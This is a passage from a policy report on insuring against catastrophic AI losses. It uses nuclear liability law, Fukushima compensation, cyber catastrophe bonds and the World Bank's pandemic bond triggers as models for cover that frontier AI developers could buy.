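Under the act, a reactor's owner is liable for all nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. After a severe release, owners also have to waive most of their legal defences, which makes them strictly liable in practice, though a victim still has to prove that radiation caused the harm.

Channelling also simplifies insurance. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers can put all the capital they are willing to risk behind one policy per site. These exclusions resemble the AI exclusions of 2026, but they come with a replacement. A family living near a reactor has no nuclear cover on its house but can claim on a $16 billion scheme, and no similar scheme exists for a business whose insurer excludes AI.

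### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium. The largest claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and private insurance covered them. Insurers had money available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses and asked families to return whatever they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million of damages and $29 million of expenses.

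The insurers paid quickly for small, obvious losses and slowly for disputed ones. The episode is weak evidence of how the scheme would cope with $10 billion of claims, because $71 million was only about half of the private cover available for that one site.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 caused far more damage than the money arranged beforehand could cover. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable without a cap, so the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owed compensation for all the damage, which was more than it could pay. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contract with the state. By 23 July 2026 it had received another ¥11.55 trillion (about $77 billion at 150 yen to the dollar) in grants from a public corporation, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The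 money arranged beforehand was 1.6% of the combined total.

The July grant followed TEPCO's 171st request. By April 2025 individuals had received about ¥4 trillion, and companies and sole traders ¥7.4 trillion, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). The state set up the corporation after the accident, and TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay it over many years. This arrangement resembles retrospective premiums, but Japan had to devise it during a crisis and the state had to advance the cash.

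An American accident on the scale of Fukushima would exceed the liability cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would rise to $47.8 billion if three reactors failed at one site, as they did at Fukushima. It puts the damage to the Japanese public at more than $90 billion, citing media reports, and Arceneaux and colleagues put total damages at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars. In either country the state would have to find tens of billions of dollars, but TEPCO remains liable for the excess, while an American owner would not be.

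### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

A liability cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against larger claims. Economists regard this saving as a subsidy, and their estimates range from $600,000 to $60 million a year per reactor.

The highest estimate of the subsidy comes from Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They fitted a curve to what owners paid for the first $160 million of cover and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then used it to price accidents with losses above the cap. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor a year under the original $560 million cap, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

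Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contract. Let D be the expected yearly damage from accidents that cost less than $160 million, and P the yearly chance of a larger one. In millions of dollars, the insurer expects to pay

D + 160P

because it also pays the first $160 million of a large accident. Dubin and Rothwell had in effect left out 160P, as if the insurer paid nothing once the damage passed its limit. They therefore attributed the whole premium to smaller accidents, which made accidents look more likely than the premium implied. In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes give corrected figures of $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

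The lowest estimate, in the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), relies on engineers' studies of accident risk instead of premiums. With a cap of about $10 billion, the office put the subsidy at about $600,000. This is inconsistent with its description of a $500 billion accident happening three times in every 100 million years, which implies an expected loss of $15,000 a year. The office warns against treating the estimate as precise.

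The estimates also differ because they all depend on accidents that nobody has observed. Heyes and Liston-Heyes tried several assumptions about the worst case for one Canadian reactor. Their estimates of the annual subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million, if the worst accident did $1 billion of damage, to C$208 million, if it did $100 billion and was ten times as likely. The size of the loss accounted for nearly all of the difference. Writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), Heyes called both the original American estimate and its correction unreliable because they assume that the insurer knows the true odds. Heyes thought the real subsidy could lie anywhere in a sixty-fold range. There are hardly any premiums for AI catastrophes to extrapolate from, so an estimate of a cap's value would be even less certain.

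### Trout's proposal for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024), then an independent researcher, proposed applying the nuclear liability rules to frontier AI developers. The rules would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A legislature might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon, or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable for such an event, nobody else would be liable, and a cap would limit the total liability. Every developer would have to carry insurance.

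Trout chose to make only developers liable because they can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their models, especially as the models act with less supervision. This would also reduce litigation. Insurers could commit more money to each developer because they would not be covering its customers and suppliers for the same event.

Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If the cap were well above a developer's assets and the law required the developer to carry insurance, more money would be available to pay claims than under unlimited liability today. Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. Trout also thinks raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would lead developers to do less business rather than take more care.

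*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Under Trout's rules, victims who could not prove negligence would want an event to qualify, because strict liability would then apply. A developer facing claims above the cap would also want it to qualify, because the cap would then limit its liability.

### Five developers under nuclear rules

Suppose such a law required each of the five imaginary developers to buy $500 million of private cover, about the most that Trout thinks insurers would sell, and charged each of them $2 billion after any accident. A $20 billion accident would then raise $10.5 billion, with $500 million from insurance and $10 billion from the developers. If liability stopped there, the other $9.5 billion of harm would go unpaid unless Congress stepped in. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing such an accident each year, the expected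 uncovered harm would be $95 million a year per developer. This amount corresponds to the nuclear subsidy.

Collecting the charges after an accident would save the five developers about $740 million a year in capital costs, but the effect on safety is less encouraging. The next table shows how the benefit is split if one developer runs the $50 million programme that halves its own risk.

| Who bears the loss | Part of the $20 billion | Yearly saving from the programme |
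|---|---|---|
| The developer responsible, through its charge | $2 billion | $10 million |
| The other four developers, through theirs | $8 billion | $40 million |
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Victims or taxpayers | $9.5 billion | $47.5 million |

With the charge alone, the programme would save the developer paying for it only $10 million a year. If the developer's private premium followed risk perfectly, the saving would be $12.5 million. Without these rules, a developer able to pay $5 billion would save $25 million, and one able to pay for the whole loss would save $100 million. The rules would therefore give both developers less reason to be careful than they have now, even though the poorer one's victims would receive more than twice as much.

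Trout's defence of the cap does not solve this problem. The scheme raises about twice the poorer developer's assets, as Trout would want, but at most $2.5 billion of that depends on the developer's own conduct. The programme pays for itself only when $10 billion depends on it. A higher cap would help much more if the developer responsible owed most of the extra money than if its rivals or a flat premium covered it.

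Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) similarly argues that Price-Anderson's pooled liability gives owners no incentive to consider the hazards of their particular plants. This overstates the problem, because an accident also wrecks the owner's reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. AI developers have less of their own property at risk. If someone used a model to shut down hospitals, the model and its data centres would still work, although the developer's reputation might not recover.

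The federal indemnity for nuclear plants had the same weakness. The government based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could reduce them only by designing a smaller plant (Trout, 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*).

The other four developers would have a stronger interest in the programme than the one deciding whether to run it. Together, the five developers and their insurers would save $52.5 million, slightly more than the programme costs, so an industry rule requiring it would narrowly pay for itself.

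A cap also gives an operator less reason to stop an accident from getting worse. Heyes and Liston-Heyes note that once damage passes the cap, the operator owes nothing for further harm. An AI developer whose damage had passed the cap would not reduce its liability by withdrawing a profitable model sooner. In Regulation, Heyes concludes that the cap leaves it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop owners from skimping on safety. If lawmakers capped AI liability at $10.5 billion, they would need a regulator able to stop developers from doing so.

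### Five payers or 95

Retrospective premiums suit an industry with many payers that keep earning after an accident.

| | American reactors | Five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per payer | $158 million | $2 billion |
| Total from the charges | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Share lost if one payer defaults | 1% | 20% |

Spread over 95 payers, the developers' $10 billion would come to $105 million each. This comparison makes the nuclear scheme look somewhat better than it is, because a company with several reactors owes a charge for each. But among five developers, the one most likely to default is the one that caused the accident, and its default would cut the amount raised by $2 billion.

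Letting developers pay in instalments would make default less likely. At the pace Price-Anderson allows reactor owners, each developer would pay about $313 million a year. Victims would wait more than six years for the full amount unless the government advanced the money, as Japan's government did.

The surviving companies might also lose their income. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline, including those the tsunami had not touched. If an AI catastrophe led governments to suspend frontier models, or customers to abandon them, all five developers would lose revenue just as their charges fell due.

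Under Price-Anderson, reactor owners owe a separate charge for each accident. If a shared flaw caused a $20 billion loss at each of the five developers, each would owe $10 billion, and the scheme would raise $52.5 billion of the $100 billion in total losses. If each developer had only $5 billion, the scheme would raise at most $27.5 billion.

### Misuse by strangers

Unlike a reactor's owner, who controls who enters the plant, a frontier developer sells access to strangers, one of whom might use a model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Price-Anderson does cover some deliberate harm, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes theft and sabotage among the causes of covered claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear law as a precedent for holding operators liable for failing to take adequate security measures.

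*Catastrophic Liability* also responds to critics who say that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control and clear physical constraints. It argues that the right comparison is with civilian nuclear power, but power stations have those features too. A saboteur has to get into one of a few dozen guarded sites, while a criminal can reach a model from anywhere, perhaps through a stolen account or copy of the model.

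Making only the developer liable is also harder to justify for misuse than for an accident. Other organizations may have been able to stop the attacker, such as the firm that sold the DNA for a pathogen or the hospital that ignored a software update. If none of them can be held liable, they have less reason to take care. A reactor owner can inspect its suppliers and write safety requirements into their contracts, but a developer may have no dealings with the DNA company or the hospital.

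Pooled charges would help when investigators can't establish which of several models an attacker used. A victim who sued one developer would then probably lose. Under a pooled scheme, each of the five developers could owe its $2 billion whichever of their models was used, as long as investigators could rule out a model from outside the scheme, such as one that anyone can download.

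## Catastrophe bonds: structure, price and capacity

Buyers of a catastrophe bond pay the whole sum upfront and lose it if the disaster it covers occurs. The money is therefore already there when an accident happens, whereas charges collected afterward depend on the companies still having money.

Insurers turned to these bonds in the 1990s. Hurricane Andrew did more than $26 billion of damage in 1992 and bankrupted 11 insurers, according to an explainer from LSE, and the survivors went looking for money outside their own industry. Most of the bonds sold since then cover hurricanes and earthquakes. None is known to cover harm done by a frontier model. (A bond covering storm damage to a data centre carries an ordinary weather risk.)

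### How the money moves

Suppose one of the five imaginary developers wants $1 billion of cover for three years. The developer is the bond's sponsor, the party buying protection. It arranges for a special purpose vehicle, a company with no other business, to issue the bonds. The vehicle signs a contract to cover the developer, sells $1 billion of bonds to hedge funds and specialist catastrophe bond funds, and holds the proceeds as collateral in safe assets that it can sell quickly.

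Each year the developer pays the vehicle a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. The vehicle passes this on to the investors, along with the collateral's earnings. The collateral behind catastrophe bonds was earning 3.7% in late May 2026, according to the trade publication Artemis. At that rate, if the developer paid a 4% coupon, investors would receive $77 million a year, with $40 million from the developer and $37 million from the collateral.

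If the disaster defined in the contract does not happen within three years, the investors get their $1 billion back. If it does, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral to the developer to settle claims, and the investors lose that part of their principal.

The bond's money is already held in an account, so it would be available even if the same event bankrupted the developer and much of the insurance industry. But the payout normally goes to the sponsor. If the sponsor were a bankrupt developer, creditors other than the victims might claim a share, unless the contract sent the money straight to victims.

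Full collateral also makes the cover expensive. When the five developers' accidents were independent, an insurer with $20 billion of capital could promise $20 billion to each of them, because two accidents in one year were so unlikely. Five separate bonds would need $100 billion of collateral, since each dollar backs only one promise. Investors can make up for some of this by holding the bond among many unrelated assets, which diversifies the risk as an insurer otherwise would. The sponsor also pays substantial setup costs for each bond.

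### Expected loss and the multiple

Investors compare catastrophe bonds by their expected loss, stated as a yearly percentage of principal. A bond with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything has an expected loss of 1%, and so does one with a 2% chance of losing half. The multiple is the coupon, excluding interest on the collateral, divided by the expected loss. A bond with a 4% coupon and a 1% expected loss has a multiple of 4. At a multiple of 1, investors would on average earn only the interest on the collateral.

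Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts the average coupon on bonds sold in spring 2026 at 6.63% and the average multiple (the coupon divided by the expected loss) at 2.29, which implies an expected loss of about 2.9%. The average multiple was 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in spring 2023. Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* that coupons fell again that month.

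Bonds covering rare disasters tend to carry higher multiples, because investors want a worthwhile return for putting their principal at risk, however small the risk. In the spring of 2026, some bonds with expected losses below 1% had multiples above 10. The riskiest bond sold had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid 26%, a multiple of 2. A bond covering a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe would therefore be at the expensive end of the market, even if investors understood the risk as well as they understand hurricanes.

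### What investors charge for cyber risk

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest existing product to catastrophe bonds for AI losses. The insurer Beazley arranged the first in January 2023 as a private deal, and later that year sponsors began selling bonds that large investors can resell. The table lists these resellable bonds up to the end of 2025. The figures come from *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) and Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, which reports multiples calculated by the rating agency AM Best.

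| Sold | Sponsor | Amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AXIS | $75 million | – |
| December 2023 | Chubb | $150 million | 6.7 |
| December 2023 | Beazley | $140 million | – |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50 million | – |
| May and September 2024 | Beazley | $370 million in two bonds | 10.5 to 11.3 |
| Late 2025 | Beazley | $300 million | 5.1 to 8.5 |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150 million | 5.4 |

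These bonds add up to $1.235 billion, about 2% of all the catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2025. Their share of the cyber insurance market is far smaller. In 2024, investors had taken on about $800 million of cyber risk through such deals, roughly 0.2% of the total limits on the world's cyber policies, which an estimate cited by Pain put at $400 billion to $450 billion. Several of the bonds were due to mature in early 2026, and Artemis did not expect sponsors to renew all of them. Beazley sought another $200 million or more in November 2026, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

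Beazley's $300 million bond has three parts, called tranches, with different risks and coupons of 7%, 9% and 10.5% (Royal Gazette). The riskiest tranche starts to lose money when one cyber event costs Beazley $500 million, and has an expected loss of 2.05% (Artemis). The safest has an expected loss of 0.82% (Artemis), and its coupon is 8.5 times that. The average multiple for property bonds in 2025 was 2.97, so investors were still charging much more for cyber risk than for storms, relative to expected losses.

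The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 tested the early cyber bonds. It caused about $15 billion of damage, most of it uninsured, according to Digital Watch's *Financial Times*, which summarizes that newspaper's report. Estimates of the insured loss collected by Artemis ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. Beazley's share was probably $80 million to $120 million, according to an analyst quoted in Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley cyber bond ‘likely’ safe from CrowdStrike loss* (2024). Its bonds were thought to cover losses above $500 million, and Artemis concluded that the outage had no chance of affecting them. No other cyber bond is known to have paid out either.

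### Reti and Weil's estimate for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Reti's firm, Exona Lab, works on measuring AI risk, so it could profit if investors needed such measurements.

Reti and Weil think that a developer might pay about $10 million a year, since leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Five developers would then pay $50 million between them. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, they calculate the coupon as

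2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Dividing $50 million by those rates gives about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The calculation counts the expected loss twice, because it adds the loss to a multiple that, by the market's usual convention, already includes it. Counting it once would give a coupon of 8% to 12% and cover of about $420 million to $625 million. The error makes little practical difference, since coupons of 10% to 14% correspond to ordinary multiples of 5 to 7, and the tranche of Beazley's bond with almost the same expected loss pays 10.5%.

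A developer selling its first bond would probably have to pay more than Beazley, which had spent years explaining its business to investors. At a multiple of 11, about what Beazley paid in 2024, the coupon would be 22% and $50 million would buy less than $230 million of cover.

Even $500 million would cover only 2.5% of a $20 billion accident. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Their estimate is small mainly because they assume developers would pay so little. At their rates, $1 billion a year from the five developers, or $200 million each, would support $7 billion to $10 billion of cover. For comparison, $200 million is a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

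A shared bond would be riskier than they assume, though, if each developer had a 1% chance per year of an accident large enough to exhaust it. With five developers whose accidents were independent, investors would have a 4.9% chance of losing everything in a year. If the coupon were four times that expected loss, it would be 19.6%, and $1 billion a year would buy about $5 billion of cover.

### The price and size of a $20 billion bond

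If one of the five developers wanted a bond to cover its whole $20 billion loss, the cost would depend almost entirely on the multiple, because the expected loss is 1% in every row.

| Multiple | Where it comes from | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Average catastrophe bond sold in spring 2026 | $460 million |
| 4 | Lowest multiple in Reti and Weil's estimate | $800 million |
| 8.5 | Safest tranche of Beazley's bond of late 2025 | $1.7 billion |
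| 11 | Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds | $2.2 billion |

At a multiple of 4, the developer would pay $800 million a year to transfer an expected loss of $200 million. Beazley's tranche is a better guide to the price, because its expected loss is close to 1% and investors find the risk similarly hard to model. Pricing based on that tranche gives $1.7 billion a year. An insurer would need to charge the same amount if all five developers' accidents shared one cause, because it would then have to hold the full $100 billion of capital.

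A developer that could pay only $5 billion would have no reason to spend $800 million a year on a bond that mostly protected other people. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of their licence.

Nobody has sold a catastrophe bond anywhere near $20 billion. The biggest of spring 2026 raised $1.5 billion for the insurer State Farm, and the average raised $236 million. One $20 billion bond would equal 30% of the catastrophe bond market. Bonds for all five developers would total $100 billion, more than the entire market and not far below the $123 billion that investors had put into insurance risk of every kind by the end of 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market*.

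Ordinary investment funds hold far more than that, so people who want to insure new risks keep looking to them, but few of these funds have shown much interest so far. One person in the market told Pain that specialist funds could in principle put 5% to 10% of their money, or $5 billion to $10 billion, into cyber risk, but thought $2 billion to $3 billion more achievable within three years. AI bonds would appeal to the same specialist funds, which could perhaps supply part of the layer between $1 billion and $5 billion, at a high price, and very little of the $15 billion above it.

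### How a bond could reward safety

One advantage of the high price is that it gives the developer a stronger incentive to reduce risk. If investors believed that the $50 million safety programme halved the developer's risk, and the multiple stayed at 4, the coupon on the $20 billion bond would fall from 4% to 2%. The developer would save $400 million a year, four times the $100 million that the programme saves society. It would even have reason to pay $300 million for a programme with the same benefit to society.

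The multiple would probably rise as the risk fell. The safest tranche of Beazley's bond has an expected loss 60% lower than the riskiest, but its coupon is only a third lower. If the AI bond's coupon fell in the same proportion to its expected loss, halving the risk would cut the coupon by just over a quarter and save the developer a little over $200 million. This is only a rough guide, because Beazley's tranches are different slices of one insurer's risk, but the saving would still be well above the cost of the programme.

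If investors cannot observe the programme, the coupon stays the same and the developer saves nothing. As with a flat insurance premium, a developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents would then be less careful with the bond than without it. The programme would break even if investors believed in just an eighth of its effect, because an eighth of the $400 million saving would cover its $50 million cost. But a developer could also save the $400 million without making anybody safer, by misleading investors into thinking it had halved its risk.

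Existing catastrophe bonds usually transfer risk without reducing it, as LSE points out, and proposals for bonds that pay for prevention have had little success. According to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, a $600 million bond for North Carolina in 2025 was the first to reward risk reduction, after several failed attempts.

Reti and Weil would set each developer's coupon at a base rate plus a surcharge that moved with its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index. A developer that became safer during a bond's term would save money without waiting to sell its next bond. An industry consortium or a standards body would build the index from the work of groups that already test frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits.

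Such groups can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack and how easily its safeguards fail. Setting a coupon also requires converting the test scores into a yearly probability of a $20 billion loss, and there are no past losses to check that estimate against. An index could more easily rank the five developers than show whether the best of them had a 1% or a 0.1% risk. A ranking would be enough to give each developer a reason to improve, provided that its rivals could not raise their scores more easily by preparing for the tests than by making their models safer.

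Under a related proposal for "AI risk bonds", each developer would define the bad outcome that triggers payment. Its supporters argue that even developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, so a regulator's fixed list would soon be out of date. Investors would demand a higher return from a developer whose definition was vague or too narrow. The money would sit in escrow and go directly to victims. The proposal mainly addresses harmful behaviour by present-day systems, such as false statements, and leaves aside disputes about extinction.

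Its supporters back it with a small economic model. An investor chooses between a safe asset with return r and a bond that pays R unless the AI system does enough harm, in which case the investor loses everything. If p is the chance of that loss as the investor sees it, the bond sells when

(1 − p) × u(R) = u(r)

where u measures how much the investor values a given amount of money, with each extra dollar worth less than the last. A higher p requires a higher R, and beyond some point no return is high enough. Better risk management lowers p. So does disclosure, as long as the investor expects the system to do less harm than the bond's threshold, because a narrower range of outcomes leaves less chance of a terrible one.

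In the model, a developer pays less when investors think it is safer, but their belief, p, may be wrong. Under the proposal, accredited auditors would address this problem by certifying how well a developer manages risk, without trying to predict accidents. Because developers would pay for the audits, the proposal's supporters suggest assigning auditors in rotation, banning them from doing other work for the same developer, and having an oversight board recheck some of their reports.

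### Whether bond prices would reveal the risk

Supporters of both proposals also expect bond prices to provide a useful public measure of how dangerous investors think AI is. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

A coupon reflects both the probability of a loss and what investors charge for bearing that risk, and this charge can change a great deal. An 8% coupon could mean a 1% risk at a multiple of 8, a 2% risk at a multiple of 4, or a 3.5% risk at the 2026 average of 2.3. The average multiple halved between 2023 and 2026 as money poured into catastrophe bonds, although the danger from hurricanes did not fall comparably. For cyber bonds, AM Best thinks lower multiples may reflect investors' growing familiarity with the product, or Beazley's and Chubb's efforts to explain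 their business. Similarly, a sale of AI bonds could fail because the contract was confusing or investors had found something better to buy, rather than because the risk was high.

Investors also rarely estimate the probability themselves, and instead start from the figures of a few modelling firms. According to LSE, when the leading firm updated its models in 2011, the risk figures for catastrophe bonds tripled on average, and nearly all its users switched to a competitor. One study found that bonds sold between 1997 and 2017 significantly underpriced the risk. These problems arose even with natural disasters, for which modellers have long records. The price of an AI bond would mostly reflect the opinion of whoever supplied the model.

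Cyber bond prices had not moved by the Monday after the CrowdStrike outage. Artemis suggested that investors might have judged the bonds safe, or might not have known about the outage when dealers drew up their price sheets on the Friday. It also noted uncertainty about what the bonds covered. The unchanged prices turned out to be right, but they don't show whether investors had assessed the outage, because prices would also have stayed the same if investors had missed it.

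Comparing coupons between developers would be more informative. If two developers sold bonds with identical terms in the same week, investors' general appetite for risk would affect both coupons alike, so most of the difference would reflect their view of the two companies. But under the AI risk bond proposal, each developer would write its own terms, so a lower coupon might mean either a safer company or a stricter definition of disaster.

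### Losses that coincide with falling share prices

Pension funds and other large investors like catastrophe bonds because a hurricane does not usually move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe probably would. Reti and Weil accept that an event bad enough to trigger a bond would also bring down AI companies' shares, so investors holding both would lose money on both at once. The model behind AI risk bonds leaves this out because its investor owns only the bond or the safe asset.

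Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by short-selling technology shares, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back more cheaply if the price falls, while collecting the coupon. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of AI bonds and expects a catastrophe to cut AI share prices by 30%. It would have to short about $333 million of shares to offset the loss of the bonds. If shares return 8% a year in normal times and the cash from the sale earns 3.7%, this would cost about $14 million a year, or 14% of the value of the bonds. That would use up even the highest coupon in Reti and Weil's estimate. If the investor expected a 60% fall instead, it would need to short only half as much, at a cost of about 7% a year.

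An investor might hedge only part of the risk, or buy options that pay out in a crash, but whoever took the other side would want payment for exposure to the same disaster. Investors as a group cannot hedge away the risk, because somebody has to own the shares.

Cyber bonds suggest that the risk of losses coinciding with a wider market fall raises the price of cover but doesn't prevent a sale. According to Pain, investors worried that one cyber incident could hit many companies and depress a wide range of assets, yet demand for Beazley's bond in late 2025 was strong enough for it to grow from $200 million to $300 million. A $500 million AI bond issue could be spread among many funds, and losing a few million on it would matter little to a fund that already owns billions of dollars of technology shares. With $100 billion of bonds for five developers, the losses would be large enough to matter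 to the funds, and would come in the same weeks as the fall in their technology shares.

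## What event would make a bond pay: triggers and the pandemic bonds

A catastrophe bond pays only if an event meets a condition in its contract, called the trigger. A hurricane bond's trigger might be based on wind speed or on insurers' total claims. AI has no agreed equivalent. A badly chosen trigger creates basis risk, the risk that the payment does not match the loss.

### Four kinds of trigger

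Suppose one of the five imaginary developers sponsors a $1 billion bond. Its contract could use any of four kinds of trigger:

- Under an actual-loss trigger, the developer proves what an accident has cost it, and the bond covers the part above an agreed amount.
- Under an industry-loss trigger, the bond pays when AI losses at all companies together pass a set total, such as $5 billion.
- Under a parametric trigger, the bond pays when a measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude, passes a set level, whatever anyone has lost.
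- Under a modelled-loss trigger, an outside firm enters measurements into a computer model chosen in advance, and the bond pays according to the loss that the model calculates.

| Trigger | Speed | Basis risk for the developer | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | Months or years | Low | The developer may settle claims too generously, because investors pay |
| Industry loss | Months or years | Medium, since its own loss may be unlike the industry's | Small if many companies contribute to the total |
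| Parametric | Days or weeks | High | Small if an outsider takes the measurement, large if the developer does |
| Modelled loss | Weeks, if the data are ready | Depends on the model | Whoever supplies the data can shade them |

The speeds for parametric and actual-loss triggers come from *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025). A parametric trigger can be even faster if the measurement is simple. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says a Caribbean insurance scheme was able to announce within hours of the 2010 Haiti earthquake that it would pay because its trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude.

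A parametric trigger pays quickly, but it can go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the bond pays although the loss was small or nonexistent, and investors lose money. In a false negative, the sponsor suffers a large loss but the measurement stays below the threshold, so the bond doesn't pay. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing a proposed trigger against past and simulated events to see when it would have paid, but for AI catastrophes only simulated events are available.

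### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried a parametric trigger for epidemics, which are harder to measure than earthquakes. After donors were slow to respond to the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, the Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries sooner. The Bank estimated that such a facility could have supplied about $100 million by July 2014, according to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*.

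The facility had a cash window, with money a committee could spend at its discretion, and an insurance window with fixed triggers. For the insurance window, the World Bank (2017) sold $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged $105 million of swaps, which are similar contracts without a bond. Donor countries paid the premiums. The expected losses below are the estimates given to investors and come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

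| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Bond coupon above LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Expected yearly loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Diseases covered | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of principal | All of it |

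The triggers had their first serious test when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the insurance window would pay $45 million once there were 250 confirmed deaths, provided that at least 20 people had also died in a second country. The number of cases also had to be growing fast enough. The outbreak lasted until 2020 and killed almost 2,300 people in Congo but only four in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance window paid nothing. The cash window provided $50 million for this outbreak, after $11.4 million for a smaller one earlier in 2018.

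For COVID-19, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases in total, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide.

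Under the contract, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019. The growth condition delayed payment. On 9 April 2020 Artemis reported that AIR's first calculation had shown no qualifying growth, possibly because cases were falling in China, which counted as a borrowing country. A second calculation, announced on 17 April, showed that the outbreak had met the condition on 31 March.

The insurance window then paid $195.84 million, made up of all $150 million of Class B and a sixth of Class A. The swaps paid their $63.3 million share in April, and the bonds' $132.5 million was due on 15 May, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The facility divided the money among 64 countries, and the last of it reached them by 30 September. The Bank did not renew the insurance window.

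### The case against the bonds and the Bank's defence

Critics objected most to the delay. The Center for Global Development calculated that the 12-week wait and the growth test together would delay any payment by more than 14 weeks. In 2014, the estimated cost of an effective Ebola response rose from $5 million to $490 million in about that time. By 2 March 2020, more than six weeks before the trigger released the money, some dealers were offering as little as 5 cents on the dollar for the Class B bonds, so investors evidently already expected to lose their money.

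Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in Nature that making the bonds attractive to investors meant "designing them to reduce the probability of ...", as quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*. The prospectus was 386 pages long. Madhav and colleagues think a good trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance, and find that the pandemic bonds' trigger fell short on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. Outsiders could not easily repeat the growth calculation.

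Mukesh Chawla, who coordinated the facility, told Financial Advisor during the Ebola outbreak that it "has been operating the way it was designed to operate". That was true of the insurance window, which the Bank had intended for epidemics that crossed borders. Madhav and colleagues think critics should have attacked the decision to exclude epidemics within one country, not the trigger that implemented it. The Bank also had the cash window for events the trigger missed.

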